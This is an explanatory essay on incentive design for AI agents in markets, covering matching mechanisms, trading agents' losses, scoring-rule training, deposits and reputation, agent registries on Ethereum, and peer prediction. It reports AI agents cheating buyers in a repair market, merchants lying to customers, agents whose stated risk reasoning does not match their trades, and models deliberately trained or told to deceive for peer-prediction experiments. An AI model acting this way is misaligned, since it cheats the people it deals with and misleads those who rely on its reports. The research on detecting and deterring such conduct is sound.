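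Under deferred acceptance, applicants apply to schools in the order of their lists, and each school provisionally holds its best applicant so far but can drop that applicant for a better one. Applying to a favorite school first doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at the others, so a truthful list is always a best choice. The agents submitted truthful lists 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment. Under random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns picking in a random order. The agents were truthful 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% in studies of people that used different instructions.

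The Boston mechanism makes each acceptance final immediately. An applicant who ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find her second choice already full, so she can do better by ranking a safer school first. The agents misreported their preferences heavily under this rule, and those who did often got a better place.

The agents did worse when the rules were complicated. Honesty is also a best choice under top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools, but Gemini was truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, lying can sometimes get an applicant a better result. The agents were truthful 87% of the time under this system and people about 70%, but the agents' lies often left them worse off. Agents also told the truth less often in the job market version than in the school or nursery version,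 although the payoffs were identical.

In their reasoning, the agents sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy, though the prompt had given neither. They may have been remembering a textbook answer. If so, they might not respond the same way to an honest market with an unfamiliar design, at least until enough people have written about it.

### Why the results differ

These experiments are consistent with the idea that models respond well to a payoff that follows directly from one decision under rules they can read, and badly to one they must infer from experience or from someone else's incentives. A matching market poses a single decision with all the rules in the prompt. In the repair market, a seller profits immediately from cheating a buyer, and GPT-5.1 did cheat. The buyers had to take the further step of predicting a seller's conduct from its markups, and they didn't. The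 merchants in the marketplace lost sales only in later rounds, after complaints, and had to connect the loss to something they had written earlier.

The age of the models is another possible explanation. Yang and colleagues used older and mostly smaller models than GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, and a newer model might make the connection without a note. Repeating their experiment on current models would help settle this.

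A bet on a prediction market is an easier case in one respect, because the prompt can include the exact payoff of each contract. A slashable deposit looks more like the marketplace penalty, because the agent loses it rarely, some time after the misconduct, and perhaps for reasons it can't see.

The agents also tended toward extremes where people were divided. A safeguard usually influences some of the people in a market, but if the traders are identical agents, it may influence all of them or none. A designer therefore can't assume that a penalty that works moderately well on people will do the same on AI.

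### Wanting a profit and making one

An agent can also try to make money and fail. *Prediction Arena* gave six leading models of the time $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Their instructions were to maximize profit and to trade only when they calculated a positive expected value, and the prompt included patterns in their past wins and losses. Every model lost money. Losses ranged from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

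The same models lost only about 1.1% on average when they traded on Polymarket with real money during the last four weeks. They could choose any market on the site, which may have helped. But they also traded much less, and Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades, so the smaller loss is weak evidence of better judgment. On Kalshi, weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions, so the losses there may mostly show that these models were bad at trading weather contracts.

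These losses could reflect poor judgment rather than indifference to profit. A trader who wants to make money will still keep buying if she mistakenly thinks she has found a bargain. All six models kept losing in the second half of the test despite reading about their earlier losses, which suggests that the feedback didn't correct their judgment. The amount of research they did also had no clear relation to their results.

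Trading costs make mistakes more expensive. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) puts Kalshi's fee for accepting a standing offer at 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract, so a buyer at that price has to be right 51.75% of the time to break even. In a replay of four Kalshi events, GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now old model, lost $110.62, while a program that traded at random lost $5.13. The model lost more because it traded about 25 times as many contracts. Its loss per contract was about 5 cents, compared with about 6 cents for the random program.

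*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose money if she sizes her bets badly. Suppose eight markets all price "yes" at 50 cents. In one of them, the forecaster correctly says 80%. In each of the other seven, she says 52% when the true probability is 45%. On average her forecasts beat the prices under the quadratic scoring rule, because her advantage in the first market outweighs her small errors in the rest. But if she buys 100 "yes" contracts in every market, she expects to make $30 on the first and lose $5 on each of the others, for a net loss of $5.

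Gu and colleagues prove that a forecaster who scores better than the market prices under the quadratic scoring rule will profit on average if she bets in proportion to her disagreement with the price and the market is liquid enough. The forecaster in the example expects to make $83 if she buys 300 contracts in the first market and 20 in each of the others. Gu and colleagues derive a similar betting rule from each of the other proper scoring rules.

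They also traded on an AI agent's forecasts with real money on Kalshi for a month and made a profit. One of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm. The result shows that fees and thin order books need not wipe out the gains, but one month of limited trading provides little evidence about how good the forecasts were.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem in stocks. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark from November, tested six agents that traded on public prices and headlines. Some beat an index fund, but a simple trend-following rule earned more than any agent. The agents picked the right kind of news but acted on it too late to profit. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall the events of 2022 from its training but made no money from them when it traded in that period. None of these agents had private data or a tested trading signal, so a professional firm's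 agent could do better.

### What operators can do with a loss

An agent's operator might respond to losses even if the model doesn't. Besides the memecoin traders, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* covers agents that users created between June and August 2026. These agents traded perpetual futures, which let a trader bet on an asset's price with borrowed money. Most traded at live prices with simulated accounts of $10,000.

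Each user set a risk slider from 1 to 5, and the agent's leverage (the size of its position relative to the money behind it) depended heavily on that setting. No other measured factor, including recent profit and loss, had a comparable effect. Median leverage was five times in both calm and volatile markets, even though a sudden move is much more likely to wipe out a position in volatile ones.

The developers asked the model to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed its position at a loss. Agents stated that distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but doing so didn't change how much they bet. Positions with a stated distance ended in forced closure 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest. The researchers think this is because agents stated the distance when they already intended an aggressive trade. The agents' statements about risk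 had little connection to what they did, as with the merchants who wrote about correcting themselves. The researchers recommend enforcing limits in the software that places the order.

A loss can change how much risk an agent takes if it leads the owner to turn down the slider, which changes the agent's bets immediately. Improving the agent's judgment this way is harder because trading results depend so much on luck. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a full year of results from a single run was not enough to tell most of the models apart. The researchers behind the futures agents replayed 416 real trading situations with several leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of the decisions, so a user who switches models after a bad month may gain nothing.

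Changing the software around a model may affect an agent's trading results more than changing the model. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng et al., 2025) combined four agent designs with five models and ran them for two months on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. The choice of design affected the results more than the choice of model.

In one week of August 2026, 15% of the futures agents made a profit, compared with 53% of a sample of small-scale human traders on the same exchange. Operators would therefore have had reason to act.

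### Training on the score

Training is the route that can change the model's judgment directly. A developer collects questions about events that have already happened, hides the outcomes, and rewards the model for good probabilities. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with a model of 14 billion parameters, using the reward

R = −(p − y)²

where p is the model's stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the quadratic rule, so the model does best by reporting the probability that its evidence supports. Designers also have to decide what a missing answer earns. One version gave −1 and a gentler one gave −0.25. The second is exactly what a model gets for saying 50%, so a well-calibrated model with any useful information still did better by answering.

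Most reasoning models learn from a simpler reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains why this should make a model overconfident. If the model picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities, its expected reward rises linearly as it moves probability to the most likely answer, so it does best by putting all its probability there. The company that paid its engineer $100 times her stated probability created the same incentive. One fix is to subtract the probability the model gave its chosen answer from the reward. On average, each update then moves the model in the direction that improves its Brier score.

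*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studies another fix, which keeps the point for a correct answer and adds a score for the model's stated confidence. The combination can work better than the confidence score alone. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions with short answers, such as names. When the model has very little confidence in its answer, being right hardly changes its Brier score, so that score alone barely rewards finding a better answer. Adding a point for being right improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score. The model then answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and made low-confidence guesses on hard questions.

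*AlphaBet* (2026) extends this kind of training to agents that forecast the same question on several dates. It also penalizes badly formatted answers and proves that this doesn't change the best forecast, because valid answers are never penalized. The logarithmic rule gives an infinitely bad score when an outcome the forecaster called impossible happens, so in practice developers score any probability below a set minimum as if it were that minimum. The rule is then no longer exactly proper, because a model gains by reporting zero for any outcome it considers less likely than the minimum.

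Training on scores seems to improve both accuracy and calibration. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, one 14-billion-parameter model matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. A model may have seen the outcomes of resolved questions in its original training data, so the survey recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. One model was trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from news stories, but according to the survey, nobody has tested whether its skill carries over to trading with real money or to tournaments against experts.

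Training a model directly on trading profits is harder. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) points out that every experimental trade on a live market spends real money and takes days to resolve, which rules out the huge number of attempts that training requires. The paper's agent, which traded on Polymarket, keeps the forecast separate from the decision about what to buy, so developers can test and improve the trading part on archived markets.

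It is also unclear how far honest forecasting would carry over to other tasks. A model that gives well-calibrated probabilities about elections could still invent features for a product listing, because the listing contains no probability to score. If nobody will ever learn whether a claim is true, the developer has to base the reward on something else, such as how well the model's report predicts what others report.

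## Deposits, reputation and replaceable identities

Usually only a model's developer can train it, so a marketplace or exchange that deals with other people's agents has to influence them from outside. A common way is to require a deposit that it can slash. The deposit deters cheating if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p × S ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the platform catches the agent, S is the stake the agent then loses, and G is the gain from cheating. To deter an agent that could gain $500, the stake must be at least $1,000 if the platform catches half of all cheating, $5,000 if it catches one case in ten, and $50,000 if it catches one in a hundred.

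A deposit can be much larger than the gain from one theft and still be too small. Suppose an agent overcharges clients by $5 at a time and the platform catches one case in a hundred. On average the agent takes $500 before it loses its deposit, so a $100 deposit won't deter it, even though that is 20 times the gain from each overcharge.

False accusations make the problem worse, because only the added risk of losing the stake deters cheating. If the platform catches 10% of cheating but also slashes honest agents' stakes 4% of the time by mistake, cheating raises that risk by only six percentage points. The stake needed to deter a $500 theft then rises from $5,000 to about $8,300, and an honest agent loses an average of about $330 per job. For this reason, the complaint-based penalty in the simulated marketplace exempted a normal level of complaints.

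### Who loses the stake

The condition works only if whoever decides to cheat also loses the money. With an AI agent, that depends on who supplied the deposit.

If operators stake their own money, slashing penalizes someone who can respond to the loss. The condition applies directly to an operator who told the agent to cheat. If the agent cheated unprompted, its operator has a reason to fix or replace it, but usually only after the first loss.

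Suppose a company offers a trading agent, and each client supplies both the trading money and the deposit. If the agent misleads other traders and the platform slashes the deposit, the client pays, perhaps without having known what the agent was doing. The company that chose the model and wrote its instructions keeps its fee, although it may lose customers. The deposit would deter cheating better if the company had to post it. But if the client told the agent to cheat, the client should pay, and the platform often can't tell which of them was responsible.

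An agent may also have no assets except its deposit. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied the equivalent problem in accident law, where people who cause harm may be unable to pay all the damages they owe. Shavell (2005) later explained that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in harmful activities too often.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $50,000 loss to others, and a $2,000 safeguard would cut that chance to 2%. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $4,000 of expected harm. But if the operator can lose only a $1,000 deposit, the safeguard reduces the operator's own expected loss by just $80. An operator can deliberately limit its losses in this way by running each agent through a separate company or account with little money in it.

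A human trader who commits fraud usually risks more than a deposit. Victims can sue for losses the deposit doesn't cover, a prosecutor may bring charges, colleagues may shun the trader, and exchanges can refuse to do business with someone they recognize. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that none of these penalties work on an agent, since nobody can shame it, imprison it or meaningfully fine it. The people behind the agent can still face all of these penalties if someone can find them.

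### Reputation and the temptation to cheat

An agent with a good reputation has something to lose besides its deposit. But clients also trust it with more money, so it has more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this trade-off. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes what it can and carries on with a damaged or brand-new reputation. The model uses these quantities:

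- F is the agent's reputation score and M is the depth of its track record, both from 0 to 1.
- v(F, M) is the value of the business that clients entrust to it, which rises with both.
- f is the fee it earns on each dollar it handles, and θ is the share of each dollar it could steal.
- κ_S is the stake it loses by cheating, as a share of the value it handles.
- a is the cost of locking up one dollar of stake for one period, such as lost interest.
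- κ_R is the cost of starting again.
- β is the value today of a dollar next period.

Cheating brings in (θ − κ_S)v − κ_R now. Honest work brings in (f − aκ_S)v, minus the cost of doing the job well. If we ignore that last cost and look only at the current period, cheating stops paying once the stake reaches

κ_S = [θ − f − κ_R/v(1,1)] / (1 − a).

Suppose an agent could steal half of the value it handles, earns a 5% fee, can start again under a new identity for free, and pays 2 cents per period for each dollar it locks up. The threshold deposit is then 0.45/0.98, or about 46%, of the value handled. To handle $10,000, the agent would have to lock up about $4,600, which would cost it $92 per period, and it would earn a $500 fee.

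This threshold leaves out future fees, so it overstates the stake that a well-established agent needs. When reputations change very slowly, a better reputation makes cheating less attractive if f/(1 − β), the value today of earning the fee forever, is larger than θ, the amount the agent could steal. With β at 0.95, a permanent 5-cent fee is worth $1, which is more than the 50 cents the agent could steal. With β at 0.8, the fee is worth only 25 cents, and a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. Gatta and colleagues note that β is lower when clients arrive less often.

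Even a patient agent may cheat if new accounts get enough business. This example keeps β at 0.95 and assumes that each account's business stays constant and that a new account handles $100 per period. An owner who cheats and restarts every period takes $50 each time, compared with $5 in honest fees. Without a stake, honesty is more profitable only for an agent that handles more than $1,900 per period. A 20% stake lowers that figure to about $920, and a 46% stake lowers it to $100, so even a newcomer does best by being honest. The short-run threshold is therefore about right for an agent with no reputation to lose. A $45 charge for each restart, without any stake, would have the same effect as the 46% stake.

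Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer, letting reputations change faster. Larger stakes generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was profitable. That range was also generally smaller when the agent had to start over than when it kept its old account with a damaged score. One bad mark can be a weaker punishment than starting from nothing because the old account keeps its long track record.

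A larger stake can also make cheating relatively more attractive to an agent with enough business. An agent that cheats loses the stake once, while an honest agent pays every period to keep it locked up. If each period costs 6 cents per dollar of stake and β is 0.95, those payments are worth $1.20 today for each dollar of stake, more than the dollar the agent would lose by cheating. Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake never makes an honest agent start cheating if reputations change very slowly and honest work stays profitable.

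But honest work may not stay profitable when detection is poor. The threshold assumes that an agent that cheats always loses its stake. If the platform catches only a share p of cheating, and starting again is free, the 1 − a in the formula becomes p − a. In the original example, with capital costing 2 cents, the required stake rises from 46% to 94% of the value handled if the platform catches only half of all cheating. If it catches only one case in ten, the required stake is 5.6 times the value handled, and locking up that much costs 11 cents per dollar of business, more than twice the fee, so honest agents would leave. With these numbers, the platform must catch more than one case in five for any stake to deter an agent that ignores the future and still leave honest work profitable.

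Gatta and colleagues also prove that raising the required stake never makes an honest agent work harder and may make it work less hard. Locked-up capital makes future business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to win that business by doing good work. They suggest paying interest on the stake and setting it just high enough to prevent cheating.

All of this assumes that the agent works out its most profitable course of action. The simulated merchants that kept lying as their ratings fell did not. Gatta and colleagues have also not yet tested their model on data from real agent markets.

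### Starting again under a new name

Reputation works poorly when an agent's owner can easily replace a bad name with a new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a large population in which players meet at random, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. If everyone treated strangers well, a player could cheat, change names and be treated well again. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly until the newcomers have built up a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation.

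Trusting newcomers with more money makes a fresh start more valuable to a cheat. With the numbers above, if clients trusted a new account with $200 per period instead of $100, honesty without a stake would pay only for agents handling more than $3,800.

Charging for names would reduce the need for dues, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a charge may exclude poor people and people unsure whether joining is worthwhile. They also describe how encryption could give people pseudonyms that they can't change. With AI agents, such a pseudonym would have to belong to the owner, who could otherwise copy an agent and present the copy as a newcomer.

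When identities are easy to replace, one owner can also pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. The owner can use 50 accounts to praise a 51st, or cheat with one account while the others keep their good reputations. According to RNWY, a site that publishes trust scores for agents, the Microsoft researcher John Douceur showed in 2002 that such attacks are always possible in a system without a trusted central authority. Software makes them easier because it can open and run the accounts.

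An ordinary bet on a prediction market mostly avoids these problems. The exchange already holds the money, so a trader can't recover a losing bet by taking a new identity. A new identity can help a trader escape later consequences, such as a ban or a bad reputation.

### Agent identities on Ethereum

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard way for AI agents to find and assess one another on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It has three registries, and each proves less than its name suggests:

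- The identity registry gives an agent a numbered token linked to a file that describes its services. The token proves which blockchain account controls the agent. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the registry can't guarantee that the advertised services work or are harmless.
- The reputation registry stores scores from other accounts. A score proves that an account posted it, and the reviewer doesn't have to show that it ever hired the agent.
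- The validation registry is for independent checks, such as a second party that repeats the job with its own money at stake. An entry proves that a particular validator gave a particular verdict. The standard leaves any slashing of bad validators to other systems.

According to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), the registries opened in January 2026 and held more than 550,000 agent identities by October. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and review up to May 13 on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. It found no working deployment of the validation registry. The other two registries were heavily used, but mostly for empty registrations and doubtful reviews.

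| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of pushing a score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

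Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first funds from the same source. Strangers can share a source of funds, so this doesn't prove coordination, but the largest groups also went through many agents giving the same scores and labels. The contract's only safeguard stops an agent's owner or operator from reviewing that agent, but an owner can get around this by opening another account.

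The scores are easy to manipulate because the registry's summary is a plain average. A single top rating can push the typical agent above 90. The registry also accepts extreme values, so one score of about −155,000 would bring the average of the most-reviewed agent, which had 1,552 reviews, from 99.9 to zero. There has been little to steal so far, since the typical agent on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received only 70 cents in total.

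Even an honest record may be a poor guide to an agent's future behavior, because the account stays the same when its owner or model changes. The identity token is transferable, so a dishonest buyer can acquire an agent with a good reputation. The owner can also replace the underlying model, which is not part of the agent's identity, as a developer pointed out in the public discussion of *ERC-8004*. The owner may also be anonymous. ERC-8004 provides what Gatta and colleagues call a protocol identity, which is an account on the blockchain, but not an economic identity, which is someone who bears the consequences.

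The payment system x402, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for data or computing as part of an ordinary web request. Zhang and colleagues report that it processed over 160 million payments in the year before June 2026. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain had neither a payment receipt nor a link to a task, and they recommend requiring evidence of this kind. Attaching payment receipts to reviews would make fake reviews more expensive, but an owner could still pay its own agent from a second account, get the money back and lose only the fees.

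*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow. The client locks up the payment, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator named in advance releases the money or refunds it. A client can then hire an agent with no reputation and recover the price if the work is bad. But the agent depends on the evaluator, and the standard allows the client to be the evaluator. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client gets a refund.

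In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant described a system in which evaluators post slashable stakes and a weighted lottery assigns them to jobs. The participant noted that an evaluator's loss must exceed its gain from corruption. This is the deterrence condition again, and it still depends on someone detecting corrupt evaluators.

### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

The most direct remedy is to verify who owns each agent. Victims can then sue the owner for more than the deposit, and a ban can cover all of the owner's accounts. Some exchanges already check their customers' identities. But verification requires honest entrants to give up privacy and spend time on paperwork, and it excludes people without the right documents. A dishonest owner can still hide behind a company with few assets, so verification works best alongside a minimum stake.

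Xu, by contrast, would give agents money and identities that don't depend on any human sponsor. Agents without assets would pledge their reputations as collateral. That seems a poor substitute, because it leaves no person for a court to pursue, and destroying an agent's reputation doesn't repay anyone it has robbed. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) instead proposes combining legally identifiable agents, hardware checks and slashing. Ruan works for the foundation behind the proposed system and illustrates the design with a hypothetical case rather than a test.

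A platform that doesn't know who owns each account can still try to limit each owner's influence. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by their source of funds and capping the weight of each group. Unrelated honest reviewers with the same source would then share one cap, and a careful attacker could evade the cap by funding each account from a different source.

Another option is to require a deposit for every account. A contributor to the discussion of *ERC-8004* argued that someone who wants 10,000 fake agents would then need 10,000 times the capital. But the owner gets that capital back unless someone detects the fraud. With a $10 deposit and a cost of capital of 2% per period, 10,000 accounts tie up $100,000 but cost $2,000 per period. Raising the deposit adds the same cost per account for honest entrants as for fraudulent ones, and it hurts those with little money most.

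Platforms can also make reputations slow to rebuild, which is a form of dues. A newcomer that handles $100 per period at a 5% fee earns only $5 per period, however good its work is, and may give up before clients trust it with more. The same contributor suggested that established agents could vouch for newcomers and lose some of their reputation tokens if the newcomer misbehaves. This would help honest newcomers that have contacts, but not those without any.

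Technical proofs can show what software an agent ran. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can produce a signed statement called an attestation. Xu explains that the attestation can show that the code matches an expected fingerprint, the hardware is genuine and the agent's secret keys were not exposed. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs or results.

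Either method could reveal that an owner had swapped the model behind a trusted account, if the proof covers the model as well as the program that calls it. Neither method shows that the software is honest, because a model can invent product features while running on genuine hardware. Honest entrants have to pay for suitable hardware or extra computation, and an agent that rents its model from another company needs that company's cooperation.

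Spending limits cap what a dishonest agent can take, so they work even if the agent ignores penalties and nobody can find its owner. The simplest version is a fixed limit in the software that sends payments. In the AgentValve system, Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to a whole network. Each agent sets a limit on how much it trusts each agent it knows, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller and each limit has enough room for the payment. The system reserves that room until the buyer reports on the result, then frees it for later payments if the report is good or removes it permanently if the report is bad.

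Suppose only two links, each limited to $10, connect honest agents to a dishonest owner. The owner can create thousands of accounts that trust each other for $1,000 each, but every payment from an honest agent still has to pass through one of those two links, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk. This kind of cap on the total at risk held in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake accounts.

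A dishonest buyer could also attack by leaving false bad reports to use up the trust between honest agents, but it must first gain a connection by paying honest sellers. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage is at most the amount the buyer has paid those sellers, multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links in a chain. If chains can have five links, a buyer that has paid $100 can destroy at most $400 of trust.

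The system depends on a starting set of agents that everyone assumes are honest, and whoever chooses them has some of the power of a central authority. A new seller pays one of them a fee for its first connection. Approving a typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is trivial for a $500 job but a lot for an agent that has only ever earned 70 cents. The limits also apply to honest sellers, so a capable newcomer can't take a $1,000 job until other agents have extended it that much trust.

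## Rewarding honesty when no outcome will be known

A bet can reward an honest forecast only once somebody learns what happened, and for many questions nobody ever will. A government that adopts a policy doesn't see what would have happened without it. A platform that removes a post as misinformation may never find out whether the post was true. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives both as cases where an ordinary prediction market would have no known outcome to base payments on. Someone who hires an AI agent for work she can't check herself, such as a long legal analysis, has the same problem.

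Other questions settle too late. At 4% interest, a promise of $1 in 50 years is worth about 14 cents today, so even a trader who is certain of the outcome has little to gain. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, Lehmann (2024) adds that some outcomes prevent payment. For example, a company might ask an analyst for the chance that it will go bankrupt next quarter and promise to pay her for accuracy afterward. She collects only if the company survives, so she does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy.

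If checking answers is expensive but possible, the buyer can check a random tenth of them and pay ten times as much for each one checked. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still makes honesty the best choice, however small the chance of a check. Random checking is better than comparing participants with each other, which makes honesty the best choice only if the others are honest too. But an agent that can tell which answers the buyer is able to check could answer only those honestly.

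### From matching answers to peer prediction

The simplest substitute for an outcome is another person's answer. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a game that showed two players the same picture and rewarded them if they typed the same label. Its weakness is that it rewards players for guessing what most people would say. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx in the picture should just type "lynx," because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

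Peer prediction instead pays for a report according to how much it helps to predict someone else's. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to AI models, a report earns

log Pr(other's answer given this report) − log Pr(other's answer).

For example, two reviewers might separately read the same contract, looking for a hidden flaw. Each finds a flaw in 20% of contracts. The chance that one reviewer finds a flaw is 40% if the other finds one and 15% if the other doesn't. The buyer calculates the score using natural logarithms and pays $100 times the result.

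| | Other reports a flaw | Other reports none | Average if she found a flaw | Average if she found none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She reports a flaw | $69.31 | −$28.77 | $10.46 | −$14.06 |
| She reports none | −$28.77 | $6.06 | −$7.87 | $0.84 |

The first payment is $69.31 because her report doubles the chance that the other reviewer reports a flaw, from 20% to 40%, and 100 × ln 2 is 69.31. She does best by reporting whatever she found, as long as the other reviewer is honest. Honest reporting earns her an average of $2.76 per contract.

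If a buyer paid $10 for any matching answers, a reviewer who found a flaw would expect $4 for reporting it and $6 for keeping quiet. Peer prediction gets her to report the flaw, even though the other reviewer will probably disagree, by paying much more for agreement on a rare answer than on a common one.

The buyer needs to know all these percentages. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, gets them from the participants. Each participant gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and an answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted.

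A puzzle from Qiu and colleagues' slides illustrates why this can favor a well-informed minority. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate? The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. People who know this can guess that many others will say 3, but people who say 3 rarely expect anyone to say 4. Suppose 30% of participants answer 4 and 70% answer 3, when the typical predictions were 10% and 90%. Those who answered 4 score ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10, and those who answered 3 score ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25.

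The original truth serum needs many participants, and Lehmann finds the evidence for it thin. Most experiments told people that honest answers would earn the most but didn't explain the formula, so they mainly tested the effect of that statement. The effect can be large. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the gift was hypothetical, and 47% when told that honesty paid. People who really had to give donated 44%. The statement itself may have caused the drop, much as a note affected the simulated merchants more than a penalty did. An AI agent that can calculate its own payoff has less reason to take such a statement on trust.

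### Letting the last forecast stand in for the outcome

Srinivasan and colleagues adapt the idea to a market. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing, such as 5%. When it closes, the final forecast is used in place of the outcome, and earlier traders earn what they would have earned on average if the event's probability equaled that forecast.

The trader in the earlier example moved the price from 0.50 to 0.70 and stood to gain $33.65 or lose $51.08. If the final price is 0.80, she receives 0.8 × $33.65 − 0.2 × $51.08 = $16.70. If the price returns to 0.50, she loses $8.72. The last few traders get a flat fee, because a trader who forecasts just before the final trader could easily mislead them.

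The final forecaster has seen every earlier forecast, so she usually knows more than anyone before her, and her forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, which means nobody gains by being the only one to lie. They assume that traders are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same beliefs, and each have separate evidence of the same hidden fact. The customers of the suspect factory met that last condition, but the traders who each saw one of two coin tosses did not. If all the traders just repeat the opening price, they earn zero.

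The proof also assumes each trader participates once, so an operator with several accounts is a problem here too. If she controls 30% of the accounts and all accounts trade in random order, one of hers will trade last about 30% of the time, setting the final price and therefore the pay for her earlier trades.

An experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, gives some support to using better forecasters' predictions as a stand-in for outcomes. The researchers assigned 1,284 people to different payment schemes. Those rewarded for predicting the forecasts of a panel with an excellent record were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcomes. Participants may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth, and Lehmann doubts that the scheme would work as well among forecasters of equal skill.

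### Training AI models on each other's answers

Qiu and colleagues use peer prediction to score AI models, with the score serving as a training reward instead of money. Each comparison involves three roles:

- The source is the model whose answer receives the score.
- The target is another model that answered the same question.
- The expert is a model, often much smaller, that estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then with it.

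To learn how the two models tend to answer, the expert reads three earlier questions with both models' answers. Every model takes a turn as source and as target. In one example, three models answer a question about the law of evidence, and one of them, Eve, writes nonsense about a mind-reading specialist. Reading Eve's answer lowers the expert's log-probability for another model's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so Eve scores −16.4 for that pair.

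The first of two theorems assumes a shared prior, meaning that all the models agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium pays any participant more. The second theorem allows the models' priors to differ, within limits, if they are drawn independently from one population. With enough participants and experts, a participant can then expect to gain very little by lying. A thousand copies of one model wouldn't provide the diversity this theorem requires, because they aren't independent draws.

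To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy from an initial 50.8%. They then collected several answers to each question, scored them by peer prediction, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it helped correct.

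| Length of deceptive training | Accuracy afterward | Accuracy after peer-prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The peer prediction training used no correct answers. The usual alternative is to have an AI judge grade each answer, but peer prediction with the tiny expert recovered more accuracy in deceptive models than a judge with 7 billion parameters did. The training seems to undo damage more than it adds knowledge, since it had little effect on models that had not been made deceptive.

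Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify a liar. They told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. When the copies were 5 to 20 times the size of an AI judge, the judge's grades identified the honest ones less accurately than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the copies were over 100 times the size of the expert.

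Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone, so its prediction hardly depends on the source's answer. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a false answer harms its prediction more.

Peer prediction's advantage over a judge depends on the expert being weak. In a test of whether scores matched correctness, peer prediction with a 7-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of −0.16, compared with 0.24 for a judge of the same size. A capable and trustworthy judge is probably the better choice when one is available. Results also varied between pairs of models, with the honest copy outscoring the deceptive one on 81% of questions in the best pairing and 44% in the worst, below the 50% expected by chance.

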